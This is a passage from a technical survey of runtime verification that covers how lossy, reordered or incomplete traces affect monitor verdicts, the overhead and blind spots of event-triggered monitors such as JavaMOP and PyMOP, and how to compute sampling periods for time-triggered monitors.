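|---|---|---|
| Loss | One state disappears | "Violated" for rules closed under dropping states; "satisfied" for rules closed under inserting them |
| Repetition | One state appears twice in a row | All verdicts, if the rule is stutter-invariant |
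| Reordering | Two neighbouring states swap places | All verdicts, if the rule depends only on which states occur |
| Corruption | One state turns into another | None, if the rule allows more than one verdict |

"No deployment before approval" can still be judged reliably when states are repeated, but not when they are lost or reordered. An invariant such as "no file is public" can be judged reliably under both repetition and reordering, and its alarms can still be trusted when states are lost. These definitions do not account for delay. If reordering moves a state with a public file from first to tenth in the trace, the alarm is still trustworthy but comes nine states later.

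A channel rarely makes just one change, but Kauffman and colleagues prove that checking a single mutation is enough. Suppose that no single mutation changes the verdict on any finite trace. Several mutations turn the original trace into the damaged one through a chain of intermediate traces, each one mutation away from the last. The assumption covers the intermediate traces too, so the verdict stays the same at every step. Conversely, a rule that withstands any number of mutations also withstands one. The chain argument also applies to trustworthy verdicts, but starts from the damaged trace and works backward.

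This result makes immunity easy to check on a monitor's automaton. The check for loss compares reading a state with skipping it. The deployment monitor moves from q₀ to q⊤ when it reads {approve}, but stays in q₀ when the channel loses that state. Since q₀ and q⊤ have different verdicts, the rule is not immune to loss. The check for repetition compares reading a state once with reading it twice. Both lead to the same automaton state from each of the monitor's three states, so the rule is immune to repetition. In larger automata, two different states with the same current verdict may still lead to different verdicts later, so the algorithm in the article follows every such pair through all further inputs to look for a difference.

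Because losing one message is equivalent to losing many, reducing the number of losses also does not make a verdict trustworthy. A channel that loses one message a year allows exactly the same trustworthy verdicts as one that loses every second message. The number of wrong verdicts will differ greatly, but these definitions cover only whether a wrong verdict is possible.

Knowing more about the channel helps. Kauffman and colleagues suggest defining narrower mutations, for instance for a protocol that may lose low-priority messages but guarantees delivery of important ones. In the deployment example, suppose the approval log is complete but the deployment log may have gaps. If the first entry the monitor sees is a deployment, no approval came earlier, so the violation is certain. If the first entry is an approval, the deployment log may have lost an earlier deployment, so the verdict has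 to be "inconclusive". If instead the deployment log is complete and the approval log may have gaps, a first entry that is an approval proves compliance, but a first entry that is a deployment is inconclusive because an earlier approval may have been lost.

### Tracking every possible state

An ordinary monitor treats the trace it sees as complete. Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer (2020), in *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams*, build monitors that account for gaps. Such a monitor tracks every state the rule's automaton could be in, given what it has seen and what it may have missed, rather than a single current state. It raises an alarm only when the error state is the only one left.

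They describe each kind of loss by listing which sequences of real events could lie behind each recorded symbol. Two kinds matter most here:

- With *dropped-count* loss, the record replaces a run of missing events with its length. A system might skip events deliberately to reduce overhead and keep only a cheap counter running.
- With *silent-drop* loss, events from a certain group may disappear without any mark. Any number of them, including none, may have happened before each recorded event.

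Take the rule that approvals and deployments alternate, with these two as the only events. Its automaton has a state W in which it waits for an approval, a state A in which it waits for a deployment, and an error state E. The record contains an approval, a gap of one event, and a deployment:

| Record | Possible states | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | W | |
| Approval | A | |
| One missing event | W or E | A deployment leads to W, a second approval to E |
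| Deployment | E | From W, a deployment without a new approval leads to E |

The monitor raises an alarm, which is correct whatever the missing event was. An ordinary monitor that ignored the gap would treat the record as an approval followed by a deployment and raise no alarm. If the record ends with an approval instead, the possible states are A and E, so the new monitor raises no alarm. The ordinary monitor would treat the record as two approvals in a row and raise an alarm, which would be false if the missing event was a deployment.

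Whether the monitor can raise an alarm may depend on knowing how many events were skipped. If both kinds of event can be dropped silently, any number may be missing, so the possible states after the first approval are W, A and E. After the deployment, W and E remain possible, so the monitor cannot raise an alarm. For the rule "no deployment before approval", even a count doesn't help much. One unknown event at the start could be an approval, which satisfies the rule permanently, or a deployment, which violates it permanently. Later events cannot rule out either possibility, so the monitor never raises an alarm after that gap.

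Kushwaha and colleagues prove that these monitors produce no false alarms. The set always contains the automaton's true state, so when only the error state is left, it must be the true one. They also prove that no monitor without false alarms can detect more violations from the same record. If the set contains any state besides the error state, some sequence of events fits the record and breaks no rule, so an alarm would be false if that sequence had occurred.

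A monitor can also use these sets to raise an alarm as soon as the error state is among the possibilities. It then misses no violation, but it may raise many false alarms. This is probably the better choice for selecting logs that a person will read, whereas an automatic shutdown should probably use a monitor that waits until the violation is certain.

Tracking sets takes little computation during the run, because an engineer can compute all transitions between sets in advance and the monitor then makes one step per recorded symbol, as usual. However, the table can become very large, since an automaton with n states can need up to 2^(n−1) sets. For large rules, Kushwaha and colleagues suggest keeping only some of the sets and replacing each of the others with a larger set that contains it. The larger set still includes the true state, so the monitor raises no false alarms. But it also includes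 more possibilities, so the monitor catches fewer violations.

They tested the dropped-count version in a simulation with 26 rules for the correct use of Java library classes. Each rule's automaton had at most five states. The traces were random sequences of 3 to 25 events. At each event, the simulated monitor switched off with a probability of 10 or 30 percent, and then missed an average of about 3 or 6 events. For violating traces of 5 to 10 events, the lightest and heaviest losses gave these results:

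| | Lightest loss | Heaviest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of switching off, average gap | 10%, 3 events | 30%, 6 events |
| Violating traces caught, depending on the rule | 60–95% | 15–71% |

Averaged over the whole simulation, the monitors processed 84.9 percent of events with the lightest losses and 54.2 percent with the heaviest. There were no false alarms, as the proof guarantees. Even with the heaviest losses, the monitors caught at least 40 percent of violating traces for 17 of the 26 rules. A rule about threads that share a random number generator stayed at 71 percent, while a rule about changing a map during iteration fell to 15 percent. Kushwaha and colleagues leave open which features of a rule explain the difference.

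These percentages may be too high for real programs. Random traces often contain the forbidden pattern more than once, so a monitor that misses the first occurrence may catch a later one. A real program may break a rule only once in a run. Kushwaha and colleagues acknowledge that real traces contain fewer violations, but argue that random traces are a fair model of the parts where something goes wrong. They also made sure that the monitor never missed the creation of an object, because it cannot follow an object without that event. Anyone who uses their method has to do the same.

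The method does not calculate how likely each possible state is, so the monitor reports nothing whether an error is 99 percent or 1 percent likely. Monitors that fill gaps with probabilities can distinguish these cases.

### Incomplete snapshots

So far, we have assumed that every state the monitor sees is complete and correct. Ferrando and Malvone (2024) drop this assumption in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*. Standard LTL monitoring treats a proposition missing from a state as false. But if a sensor has failed, the proposition may be missing because its truth value is unknown.

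Ferrando and Malvone use the example of a simulated rover that inspects barrels in a nuclear facility. One rule forbids the rover to abort its mission and return to base unless it detects gamma radiation. In their sample trace, the rover returns to base in a state that does not list gamma radiation, and the standard monitor reports a violation. But if the radiation sensor was broken, the rover could have been right to return. They therefore replace each proposition with two, one for "known to be true" and one for "known to be false". If a state contains neither, the proposition's value is unknown. Their method also covers propositions that the monitor cannot tell apart.

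Incomplete snapshots weaken the guarantee for invariants. Suppose the rule is that encryption is always on, and one snapshot fails to read the encryption setting. If the monitor treats the missing value as "off", it raises a false alarm, even though the rule is closed under dropping states and stutter-invariant. If it discards the whole snapshot, it only skips a state, and its alarms stay reliable. Discarding the snapshot is simpler, but the two-proposition method keeps the snapshot's other readings.

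A snapshot can also combine values from different moments. Suppose a deployment must never run during a backup. The monitor reads *deploying* as true, the deployment ends, a backup starts, and the monitor then reads *backup* as true. The snapshot shows a violation that never occurred. In Kauffman and colleagues' terms, this is corruption rather than loss, and no verdict is trustworthy under unrestricted corruption. A monitor that checks several values together therefore needs to read them in a single operation or stop the system from changing them while it reads.

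## What event-triggered monitors cost and overlook

An event-triggered monitor depends on the monitored system to call it at every relevant change. Each call takes time, and if a change happens without a call, the monitor misses it.

### From an action to a verdict

Setting up an event-triggered monitor starts with deciding which operations count as events. Shen, Yaseen and colleagues (2025), in *A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation*, describe PyMOP, a monitoring tool for Python, and use it to look for a well-known security mistake. A program checks whether a user may read a file and then opens it, but an attacker can replace the file between the two steps. The events in their rule are calls to os.access, which checks permissions, and calls to the built-in function open.

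Next, somebody has to add instrumentation, the extra code that reports events to the monitor. It can go in at several levels:

- A compiler or loader can add it to the program's own code. Guan and Legunsen (2024), in *An In-Depth Study of Runtime Verification Overheads during Software Testing*, measured the overhead of JavaMOP, a tool that does this whenever Java loads a new part of a program.
- A tool can replace a library function with a wrapper that reports the call and also runs the original function. Python programmers call this "monkey patching", and PyMOP relies mostly on it.
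- The operating system can report every request a program makes to it, such as opening a file. This works for programs in any language but does not show changes to variables inside a program.

When an event occurs, the program either pauses until the monitor has finished or sends the monitor a copy of the event's details and continues running.

The monitor then has to find the right automaton and move it one step. PyMOP keeps a separate automaton for each file, because a single automaton for the whole program would raise a false alarm when the program checks the permissions of file A and then opens file B. For rules that relate several objects, such as a collection and its iterators, PyMOP keeps an automaton for each relevant combination. Searching for the right automaton adds overhead to every event.

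### Stopping an action before it takes effect

Instrumentation can call the monitor before or after an action. If the call comes before, the monitor can block the action. Suppose the deployment monitor is in its starting state q₀ and the program is about to deploy. The monitor computes that *deploy* would lead to the state "violated" and blocks the call, so the trace never becomes a bad prefix. A periodic monitor can't block the deployment this way, because nothing makes the deployment wait for the next check.

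When a system is about to break a rule, a monitor can steer it towards safe behaviour instead of refusing the call, as Medhat, Bonakdarpour and colleagues describe in *Runtime Monitoring of Cyber-physical Systems under Timing and Memory Constraints*.

A monitor can block an action only if the program waits for the verdict instead of sending the monitor a copy of the event and continuing. The monitor must also be able to reach that verdict before the action runs, when it can read a call's arguments but not its result. A request for approval can fail, so a monitor that counted the request itself as an approval could let an unapproved deployment through. For this rule, it makes sense to report *approve* after the approval has succeeded and *deploy* before the deployment starts.

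Reporting an action before it happens can also cause a false alarm. Under the rule "at most one deployment", a monitor that counts attempts would block the second attempt even if the first had failed. To avoid this, the monitor also needs an event after each attempt that records whether it succeeded.

A blocking monitor can itself make the mistake that PyMOP checks for. If it approves a file by name and the program then opens that name, an attacker can swap the file between the two steps. To prevent this, the monitor has to check the same object that the action will use.

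### What each event costs

Suppose relevant events occur at a rate of λ per second and the monitor needs c_event seconds for each. A periodic monitor needs c_sample seconds for each snapshot and takes one every T seconds. As shares of processor time, the overheads are:

event-triggered overhead = λ · c_event

periodic overhead = c_sample / T

With 2 microseconds per event and a 20-microsecond snapshot every 10 milliseconds, this gives:

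| Events per second | Event-triggered | Periodic |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 200,000 | 40% | 0.2% |

The two monitors have the same overhead when the event rate λ equals c_sample / (T · c_event), which is 1,000 events a second here. Below that rate the event-triggered monitor has less overhead, and it has almost none when no events occur.

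The effect of a 40 percent overhead depends on where the events come from. If they arrive from outside, like network messages, the monitor takes 40 percent of the processor's time. At 500,000 events a second, it would take all of the processor's time. If the program produces the events itself and waits for the monitor each time, the program slows down and produces events less often. Work that took one second and produced 200,000 events now takes 1.4 seconds.

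The periodic monitor's overhead stays constant because a snapshot contains only the current state, whether one event or 2,000 have occurred since the last check. If the monitor reads an event record instead, its overhead also grows with the event rate.

### Why real-time engineers plan for the burst

In a hard real-time system, such as the brakes of a car, a correct result that comes too late can be catastrophic. Suppose a control program needs 7 milliseconds of processor time in every 10-millisecond cycle. The periodic monitor raises this to 7.02 milliseconds, and so does the event-triggered monitor at 1,000 events a second, or ten per cycle. But if a burst raises the rate to 200,000 events a second for a whole cycle, the event-triggered monitor needs 4 milliseconds to process 2,000 events. The total is then 11 milliseconds, so the program misses its deadline.

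This problem is hard to see in the average overhead, because over a minute with one such burst and 1,000 events a second otherwise, the monitor uses only about 0.21 percent of the processor. Wu (2013), in *Methods for Reducing Monitoring Overhead in Runtime Verification*, points out that the resulting failure is also hard to debug if the system meets its deadlines without the monitor.

Engineers therefore have to reserve enough processor time for the worst burst. If events are always at least 5 microseconds apart, at most 200,000 can occur each second, and reserving 40 percent of the processor is enough. On an ordinary day, the monitor will use almost none of that time. Tasks without deadlines can use the rest, but engineers cannot promise it to any task that has a deadline. If there is no minimum time between events, no reservation is large enough. Kopetz (2002) observes in *Time-Triggered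 Real-Time Computing* that the observer and the communication system would then have to be infinitely fast.

Kopetz sums up the choice as one between the flexibility of event-triggered systems and the predictability of time-triggered ones. Wu explains that this predictability lets designers include a periodic monitor in the schedule and check before deployment that every deadline still holds. However, TU Dresden's lecture slides *Real-Time Scheduling* (2026) list higher resource requirements and high energy consumption among the drawbacks of time-triggered systems, because these systems plan for worst-case running times and stay continuously active.

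Most software has no such deadlines. A burst that makes a test suite or a nightly data import run a little longer usually harms nobody, and the total time matters more than the worst 10 milliseconds.

### Measured overhead in ordinary software

Guan and Legunsen measured overhead on the unit tests of open-source Java projects, and Shen and colleagues did the same for Python. Unit tests are short programs that check parts of a larger program. Both groups monitored many rules at once, mostly about the correct use of standard libraries. Each factor in the table is the running time with monitoring divided by the running time without it. The Python factors are for the fastest of four monitoring algorithms.

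| | Java (JavaMOP) | Python (PyMOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 1,544 | 1,463 |
| Unit tests | 182,547 | 290,133 |
| Rules | 160 | 73 |
| Median test time without monitoring | 2.0 s | 1.1 s |
| Median factor | 7.9 | 5.8 |
| Mean factor | 23.6 | 12.3 |
| Highest factor | 5,002.9 | 848.8 |

The means are far above the medians because a few projects slow down far more than the rest. In one Java project, tests that normally take 47 seconds took more than a day with monitoring. In 40.9 percent of the Java projects, monitoring added less than 12.48 seconds, a delay that earlier researchers had called acceptable for testing.

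These factors are much larger than the percentages in the cost model, partly because the model leaves out the fixed overhead of adding JavaMOP's instrumentation before monitoring can begin. Guan and Legunsen used a profiler, which shows where a program spends its time, and found that instrumentation took 60.5 percent of the total. Processing events and managing automata took 15.5 percent, and waiting for locks, which stop parallel parts of a program from interfering with each other, took 9.3 percent.

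Their totals allow a rough check of the 2 microseconds in the example. Monitoring added about 380,000 seconds over all projects, and the programs produced about 220 billion events, which gives 1.7 microseconds per event. This average mostly reflects a few projects with billions of events. Dividing the median added time, 18.9 seconds, by the median number of events, 160,000, gives almost 120 microseconds, because the fixed instrumentation time is spread over far fewer events. A test suite that runs after every code change repeats the instrumentation each time, while a server that runs for months needs it only once, at startup.

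Instrumentation does not always take up most of the running time. In a comparison with 22 rules on 840 Python projects, it took only 590 of PyMOP's 9,020 seconds. It took 29,382 of the 38,385 seconds for DynaPyt, another Python tool, which rewrites source code instead of wrapping functions. DynaPyt's total was higher although it did not monitor outside libraries in that comparison. In the roughly 4 percent of Java projects with the highest overhead, monitoring took longer than instrumentation, including a day for a single rule in one project.

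Event counts also predict the slowdown poorly. Guan and Legunsen found a correlation of only 0.1 between the number of events and the added time, and 0.44 after removing outliers. Some projects with few events had very high overheads.

Some of the overhead in such studies comes from flaws in the tools. While profiling, Guan and Legunsen found a bug that had been in JavaMOP since 2013. The tool caused an error and read the error report to find where in the code a violation had occurred, although it already had the location. Fixing the bug reduced the time this took in one project from 1,101 seconds to 23 seconds.

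Monitoring fewer rules can add much less overhead. *Diagnosing Violations of State-based Specifications in iCFTL* (2025) tests instrumentation that also collects the information needed to explain a violation, using one test case per rule. The overhead exceeded 20 percent for only two rules, and for one of those it exceeded 100 percent.

Neither of the two large studies measured software in everyday operation. Guan and Legunsen also excluded 2,001 projects in which JavaMOP failed or found no events. Their results are good evidence of the overhead of checking many rules during testing, but they don't show how much checking one well-chosen rule would slow down a server.

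### Ways to reduce the overhead

Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can show that some events never need reporting. If every path to a deployment function passes through a successful approval, that function needs no instrumentation for the deployment rule. But the analysis can be slow. Guan and Legunsen mention an earlier method, for removing repeated monitoring inside loops, that took hours on single versions of benchmark programs.

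PyMOP uses an analysis that takes less computation and is done on the rule instead of the program. It identifies which events must occur before a violation is possible, and the monitor creates no automaton until they have. The algorithm that uses this analysis had a mean factor of 12.3, against 34 for the simplest algorithm that monitors during the run. The choice of algorithm often makes little difference, though, and in 849 projects the running times were within two seconds of each other.

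After a code change, a tool can monitor only the rules that the change might affect. Some versions of this method save more time by leaving out libraries, but they can then miss new violations. In *Fine-Grained Analyses for Evolution-Aware Runtime Verification*, Jiang, Guan and colleagues combined a method of this kind with regression test selection, which reruns only the tests that a change might affect. They found the combination faster than either method alone.

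Another way to save time is to add the instrumentation before the tests start. Guan and Legunsen tried this on 1,532 projects, and it failed on 253 of them, often because of conflicts with other tools. On the rest, the overhead during testing fell by a factor of 8 on average, but instrumenting all the libraries took so long that the whole process was slower. When they instrumented only the parts that had changed since the previous version, the method was up to 4.53 times as fast as a recent technique for monitoring only affected rules.

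In testing, monitors could save the most work by skipping repeated traces. Of the 3.4 billion traces that JavaMOP's automata received in 1,454 projects, only 0.13 percent were unique. The rest repeated the same path through the program under the same rule, so they could not reveal a new bug. Even a method that created only the necessary automata would have to process 38.84 percent of the events, because the unique traces are long.

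Several newer tools are designed to exploit this repetition. An abstract in the programme of SPLASH (2025), a programming languages and software conference, reports that a new version of LazyMOP, which skips repeated traces, is up to 3.9 times as fast as the original. The abstract also reports that it speeds up two other techniques by up to 4.6 times without losing any violations. Kim, Dutta and Legunsen (2025), in *Faster Runtime Verification during Testing via Feedback-Guided Selective Monitoring*, use feedback to choose what to monitor.

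Skipping repetitions makes sense for finding bugs, because a bug needs to show up only once. It would be a mistake in a monitor that protects a running system, because each repetition can do harm. If the same code tries to make the secret file public a thousand times, the monitor needs to block every attempt.

Postponing the analysis does not necessarily help either. On 68 of the Python projects with the highest overheads, PyMOP's offline method, which records all events and analyses them afterwards, had a mean overhead factor of 95, compared with 11 for the fastest method that analyses events as they occur. The offline method was the simplest algorithm in the tool, so a better one might reduce the difference.

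### Blind spots of instrumentation

In the Vigilare test, every change passed through the one place that the event-triggered monitor watched, but in ordinary programs, relevant changes can happen in many places. For example, PyMOP's file rule covers the function open, but Python programs can also open a file with the lower-level function os.open, which the rule as written does not count as an event.

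Shen and colleagues compared several kinds of instrumentation for the same rules. PyMOP reported 742 violations with plain Python wrappers and 5,813 when it also wrapped built-in Python functions written in C. The plain wrappers missed at least 87 percent of what the more thorough instrumentation found, and they gave no sign that anything was missing, since the monitor simply received fewer events.

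Missing events can also cause false alarms, as skipped states can. Suppose a program must use every file it opens. If it opens a file and a library reads it through a function without instrumentation, the monitor reports a violation even though the file was used. Shen and colleagues inspected 240 distinct violations by hand and judged that 103 were not bugs. The causes they list include unmonitored file accesses in outside libraries, rules that were too strict, and valid uses that the rules did not allow for.

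A monitor also misses whatever happens before it starts. PyMOP runs as an extension of a testing tool and starts only when that tool loads it, so it missed 12 violations that two other monitoring tools found. Six of those were real bugs. A bug in the other tools also kept them from recording some violations. Shen and colleagues discovered both problems only by comparing the tools' results, which is probably the most practical way to look for violations that a monitor misses.

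A monitor can miss changes that happen within a single event. Suppose a function called *share* makes the secret file public, sends somebody a copy and makes the file private again. If the instrumentation reads the file's permissions only before and after *share*, the file is private both times. The monitor misses the change just as a periodic monitor misses changes between snapshots, but here the gap lasts as long as the function call. Similarly, if a single *release* command both approves and deploys, one event for the whole command does not show which happened first. Instrumenting the smaller operations inside the function or command solves this, but it produces more events and adds overhead.

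Events can get lost on the way to the monitor. Suppose a monitor runs on its own processor and needs 10 microseconds per event, so it can process 100,000 a second. During a burst of 200,000 a second, the queue grows by 100,000 events every second, and a 1,000-event buffer overflows after 10 milliseconds. Medhat and colleagues allow no dropped events, so they require that the number of events between two runs of the monitor never exceed the buffer's size. If a system cannot guarantee this, it can make the program wait whenever the buffer is full, but then the burst delays the program again.

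Kopetz explains why a lost event does more damage than a lost snapshot. A snapshot might record that a valve is open at 75 degrees. If one is lost or arrives twice, the next one still gives the correct position. An event might record only that the valve has moved by 5 degrees. If the observer calculates the position from such events, losing one or counting one twice makes every later position wrong, so each event has to arrive exactly once.

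Reordering is hard to repair when events come from different computers. Their clocks never agree perfectly, and Kopetz shows that two computers can give the same event timestamps that differ by one tick. Timestamps therefore cannot reliably order a deployment on one machine and an approval on another if the two happen very close together. Kopetz's solution is to allow events only during short intervals, separated by gaps long enough to cover the clocks' disagreement. Events in different intervals then have a clear order, and events in the same interval count as simultaneous. This works for actions that the computers control, but for events from outside, the computers must first agree on which interval each belongs to.

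The monitor can also change the behaviour it observes. Its extra code changes how long each operation takes, and waiting for its locks changes the order in which parallel parts of a program run. A violation that depends on two operations happening at almost the same moment may therefore appear or disappear when the program is monitored. In one of the Java projects, the tests even ran 14.5 seconds faster with monitoring, which Guan and Legunsen attribute to accidental changes in how the program used and cleaned up its memory.

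Even complete and undisturbed instrumentation cannot wake a monitor when the violation consists in nothing happening, such as a revocation that never comes.

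## Choosing a sampling period that misses no state change

A monitor that samples every T seconds catches every violation that stays visible for at least T seconds, so T must be no longer than the shortest possible violation to guarantee that none is missed. Violations have no minimum duration when anyone can change a file's permissions at any moment. Variables inside a program are easier to monitor, because only certain instructions write to them and each instruction takes at least a known time to run. Bonakdarpour and colleagues use these two facts to calculate the longest sampling period from a program's code, meaning the largest T at which a periodic monitor still sees every change to the watched variables. They published a first version in 2011 and extended it in 2013.

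Fischmeister and Ba (2010), in *Sampling-based Program Execution Monitoring*, had already calculated sampling periods for debugging. Their samples had to be close enough together to show which path a program took through its code. A monitor for a temporal safety property instead needs the values that certain variables took along that path.

### From the code to the sampling period

Bonakdarpour and colleagues explain the method with a short C program that reads a number, *a*. If *a* is odd, the program prints a message, writes *b*, writes *c* and jumps to the end. If *a* is even, it prints a different message and ends. The rule mentions *b* and *c*, and every instruction takes one time unit. The calculation has five steps:

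1. **Draw the control-flow graph.** Each vertex is a basic block, a run of instructions that the program always executes together. An arc leads from one block to another if the second can run directly after the first. The example has a start block (read *a*, test it), an odd block with four instructions, an even block with one, and the end.
2. **Weight the arcs.** Each arc gets the best-case execution time of the block it leaves. Both arcs out of the start block weigh 2, the arc from the odd block to the end weighs 4, and the arc from the even block to the end weighs 1.
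3. **Isolate the watched writes.** Every instruction that writes a watched variable gets a block of its own. The odd block splits into four blocks of weight 1: print, write *b*, write *c*, jump.
4. **Collapse the other blocks.** To remove a block, connect each block before it directly to each block after it, and add the two weights. If this creates two arcs between the same pair of blocks, keep the one with the smaller weight. Only the start, the end and the watched writes remain.
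5. **Take the smallest weight** among the arcs that leave a watched write.

After step 4, the example has four arcs:

| Arc | Weight |
|---|---|
| Start → write *b* | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Write *b* → write *c* | 1 |
| Write *c* → end | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Start → end | 2 + 1 = 3 |

Two of these arcs leave a watched write, and their weights are 1 and 2. The longest sampling period is therefore 1. (The published graph gives the first arc a weight of 4, one more than the rule yields, but arcs that leave the start do not affect the result.)

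Collapsing a loop that contains no watched write leaves a block with an arc to itself. The method deletes this arc because further iterations of the loop only add time between consecutive writes, so they can't shorten the smallest gap.

The weights are best-case times because a slower run only moves the writes further apart. Bonakdarpour and colleagues consider these times easy to obtain, since processor manufacturers publish them for each instruction. Adding them up is safe on a processor that finishes one instruction before it starts the next, but on a processor that runs several instructions at once, the gap between two writes can be shorter than the sum. The analysis also has to find every instruction that can write a watched variable, which is hard in programs that write to memory through pointers.

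### Why the verdict stays the same

Let û be the complete trace of the program so far and u the trace that the monitor gets from snapshots at the longest sampling period. Bonakdarpour and colleagues prove that for every LTL formula φ without "next", the monitor reaches the same three-valued verdict on both:

[u ⊨ φ] = [û ⊨ φ]

So the monitor neither misses a violation nor raises a false alarm. The theorem depends on several conditions:

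- The program is sequential, meaning that no other thread changes the watched variables in the meantime.
- The monitor takes its first snapshot when the program starts.
- The program stops while the monitor reads, and it never stops in the middle of an instruction. All values in a snapshot then come from the same moment.
- Reading the variables and evaluating the rule take no longer than T.

Watched writes are always at least one sampling period T apart, so each new value is still in place at the next snapshot, and the snapshots show the changes in the right order. The monitor's copy of the trace therefore differs from the real one only by repeated states, which cannot change the verdict on a stutter-invariant property, such as a formula without "next".

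The published proof instead derives the verdict on a compound formula from the verdicts on its parts. This step isn't always valid with three verdicts. "Approval happens eventually" and "approval never happens" are both inconclusive at the start of a trace, but a rule that requires both is violated from the start. The theorem still holds because the argument from stutter-invariance doesn't use this step.

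The sliding window lets engineers add code without recalculating T, as long as the new code does not bring two watched writes closer together. It also lets a crashed monitor restart at any time and detect every change from then on. The restarted monitor has no record of what happened while it was down, though, so an approval during that time can still lead to a false alarm.

The last condition is the hardest to meet, although Bonakdarpour and colleagues call it realistic, for instance if a separate processor core evaluates the rule. In their own example, the monitor has to interrupt the program after every instruction, so T would be 10 nanoseconds on a processor that executes 100 million instructions a second. The 20-microsecond snapshot from the earlier overhead example takes 2,000 times as long. Their monitor restarts its timer only after each reading, so slow readings don't make it miss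 changes, but this program would run about 2,000 times slower. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) sets a similar requirement for monitors that hand control to a trusted controller when the risk rises, and notes that limits on computing time can make it impossible to meet.

Even where the period is feasible, it doesn't reduce how often the monitor runs. An event-triggered monitor runs once per watched write. The periodic monitor runs at least that often, because no two watched writes can fall between the same two snapshots, and it also runs when nothing has changed. Its advantage is a steady overhead. To lower the overhead as well, it has to handle several changes in one run.

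### Storing changes between snapshots

The program makes this possible by keeping a history of changes in spare memory. Another example from Bonakdarpour and colleagues shows how much the history lengthens the sampling period. A program sets a watched variable x to 1, sets it to a·b one time unit later, and sets it back to 1 four units after that. To be sure of seeing a·b, a monitor without a history has to take a snapshot every time unit. With longer gaps, it might read 1 in two consecutive snapshots and miss a·b.

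Now the program copies the middle value into a second variable, x′, right after writing it. If the monitor reads x and x′ together, the middle write no longer needs its own snapshot. The method removes this write from the graph as it would an ordinary block, merging its two arcs into one of weight 1 + 4 = 5. The monitor can then wait five time units between snapshots instead of one. Two consecutive snapshots may still both show x = 1, but x′ holds the value a·b that x had in between.

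In the first example, storing the new value of *c* merges the arc of weight 1 between the two writes with the arc of weight 2 to the end. The smallest gap after a watched write is then 3, so storing one value triples the sampling period. Copying the value also takes time, but this is harmless because it only moves the writes further apart.

For a rule without "next", the verdicts stay the same because the monitor processes the stored values as though it had read each one directly. The verdicts may come later, since a violation can now go undetected for up to the longer period T. Bonakdarpour and colleagues suggest setting a maximum tolerable delay for the watched variables as another condition when choosing the period.

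### Which changes to store

Storing more changes allows a longer sampling period but uses more memory. Bonakdarpour and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a program can reach a sampling period of at least X by storing at most Y of its watched writes. No known algorithm solves any NP-complete problem quickly in every case, and a fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for all of them.

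Their proof uses the vertex cover problem, which belongs to this family. The problem is to decide whether K vertices of a graph are enough to touch every edge. To turn this into a question about storage, they treat each vertex as a watched write, give every arc between two writes a weight of 1 and require a sampling period of 2. An arc of weight 1 is too short, so the program has to store at least one of the two writes it connects. Storing a write merges the arcs that met at it into arcs with a weight of at least 2. Storing K writes is therefore enough exactly when K vertices touch every edge.

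For programs of moderate size, a general-purpose solver can still find the best choice. Bonakdarpour and colleagues translate the problem into an integer linear program, a standard form in which a solver minimises a sum under linear conditions on whole numbers. Let S be the desired period and w(u, v) the weight of the arc from u to v. Each write v gets a variable x_v, which is 1 if the program stores the write and 0 if it doesn't. The solver then has to

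minimise Σ x_v, subject to w(u, v) + S·x_v ≥ S for every arc (u, v).

The condition requires the arc into v to weigh at least S, unless the program stores v. Further conditions then add the weight of the arc into v to the weights of the arcs that leave v.

In the first example with S = 3, the arc from write *b* to write *c* gives the constraint 1 + 3·x_c ≥ 3, so x_c must be 1. The arc's weight of 1 carries over to the arc from write *c* to the end, which now weighs 2 + 1 = 3. This meets the minimum of S, so the solver stores only *c*.

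Suppose a loop contains two watched writes. Storing the first leaves the second with an arc back to itself. If the program also stored the second, each round of the loop would add values to the history, and because the graph does not show how many rounds there will be, no amount of memory would be certain to be enough. The method therefore leaves at least one write in every loop unstored, and the time for one round of the shortest such loop limits the sampling period.

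Because of this limit, a history lengthened the sampling period only a little in the benchmark programs that Bonakdarpour and colleagues used, where most watched writes were inside loops. In one program, fibcall, it did not lengthen the period at all. To work around the limit, they ran the programs with a tool that counts how often each line executes, and used the counts to estimate the maximum number of iterations of each loop. If a loop runs at most 100 times and writes an integer each time, they reserve space for 100 integers.

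Using the maximum observed in test runs as a loop's limit allows long sampling periods but weakens the guarantee. The theorem holds for every input because it follows from the structure of the code, whereas a later input may make the loop run longer than it did in testing and overflow the history. For a safety-critical system, engineers would need to prove the limit or write it into the loop.

### Approximate solutions for larger programs

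The solver needed an average of 56 seconds for these benchmark programs, and Bonakdarpour and colleagues concluded that they were nowhere near its limits. Larger programs do reach them. Navabpour, Wu and colleagues, in *Efficient Techniques for Near-optimal Instrumentation in Time-triggered Runtime Verification*, tested the same approach on MiBench, a collection of typical programs for embedded systems, and compared it with three faster methods that may store more writes than necessary:

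- The greedy method repeatedly looks for the write with the most arcs shorter than the desired period, and stores it.
- The vertex-cover method uses a known approximation algorithm to find a small set of writes that touches all arcs in the part of the graph where gaps are too short, and stores the whole set. It repeats this until no gap is too short.
- The genetic algorithm starts with many random choices that reach the desired period. It combines and alters them over many generations and keeps the choice with the fewest stored writes.

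All three accept only choices that reach the desired period, so a poor choice wastes memory without hiding any change. The desired period was 40 times the one without a history. The table shows the solving time for four of the eight programs and, in brackets, how many times as many writes each method stored as the exact solution:

| Program | Blocks in the collapsed graph | Exact | Greedy | Vertex cover | Genetic |
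|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRC | 13 | 0.35 s | 0.0002 s (3.5) | 0.09 s (3) | 0.25 s (1.5) |
| FFT | 47 | 269 s | 0.004 s (1.7) | 0.17 s (1.8) | 74 s (1.1) |
| Blowfish | 177 | 5,316 s | 0.04 s (7.8) | 0.89 s (8) | 383 s (2.5) |
| Susan | 20,259 | no solution | 3,181 s | 26,211 s | 923 s |

The genetic algorithm usually came closest to the optimum, but for Susan, an image-processing program, it stored 222 writes, while the greedy method stored 104 and the vertex-cover method 180. Navabpour and colleagues think the structure of the graph matters more than its size.

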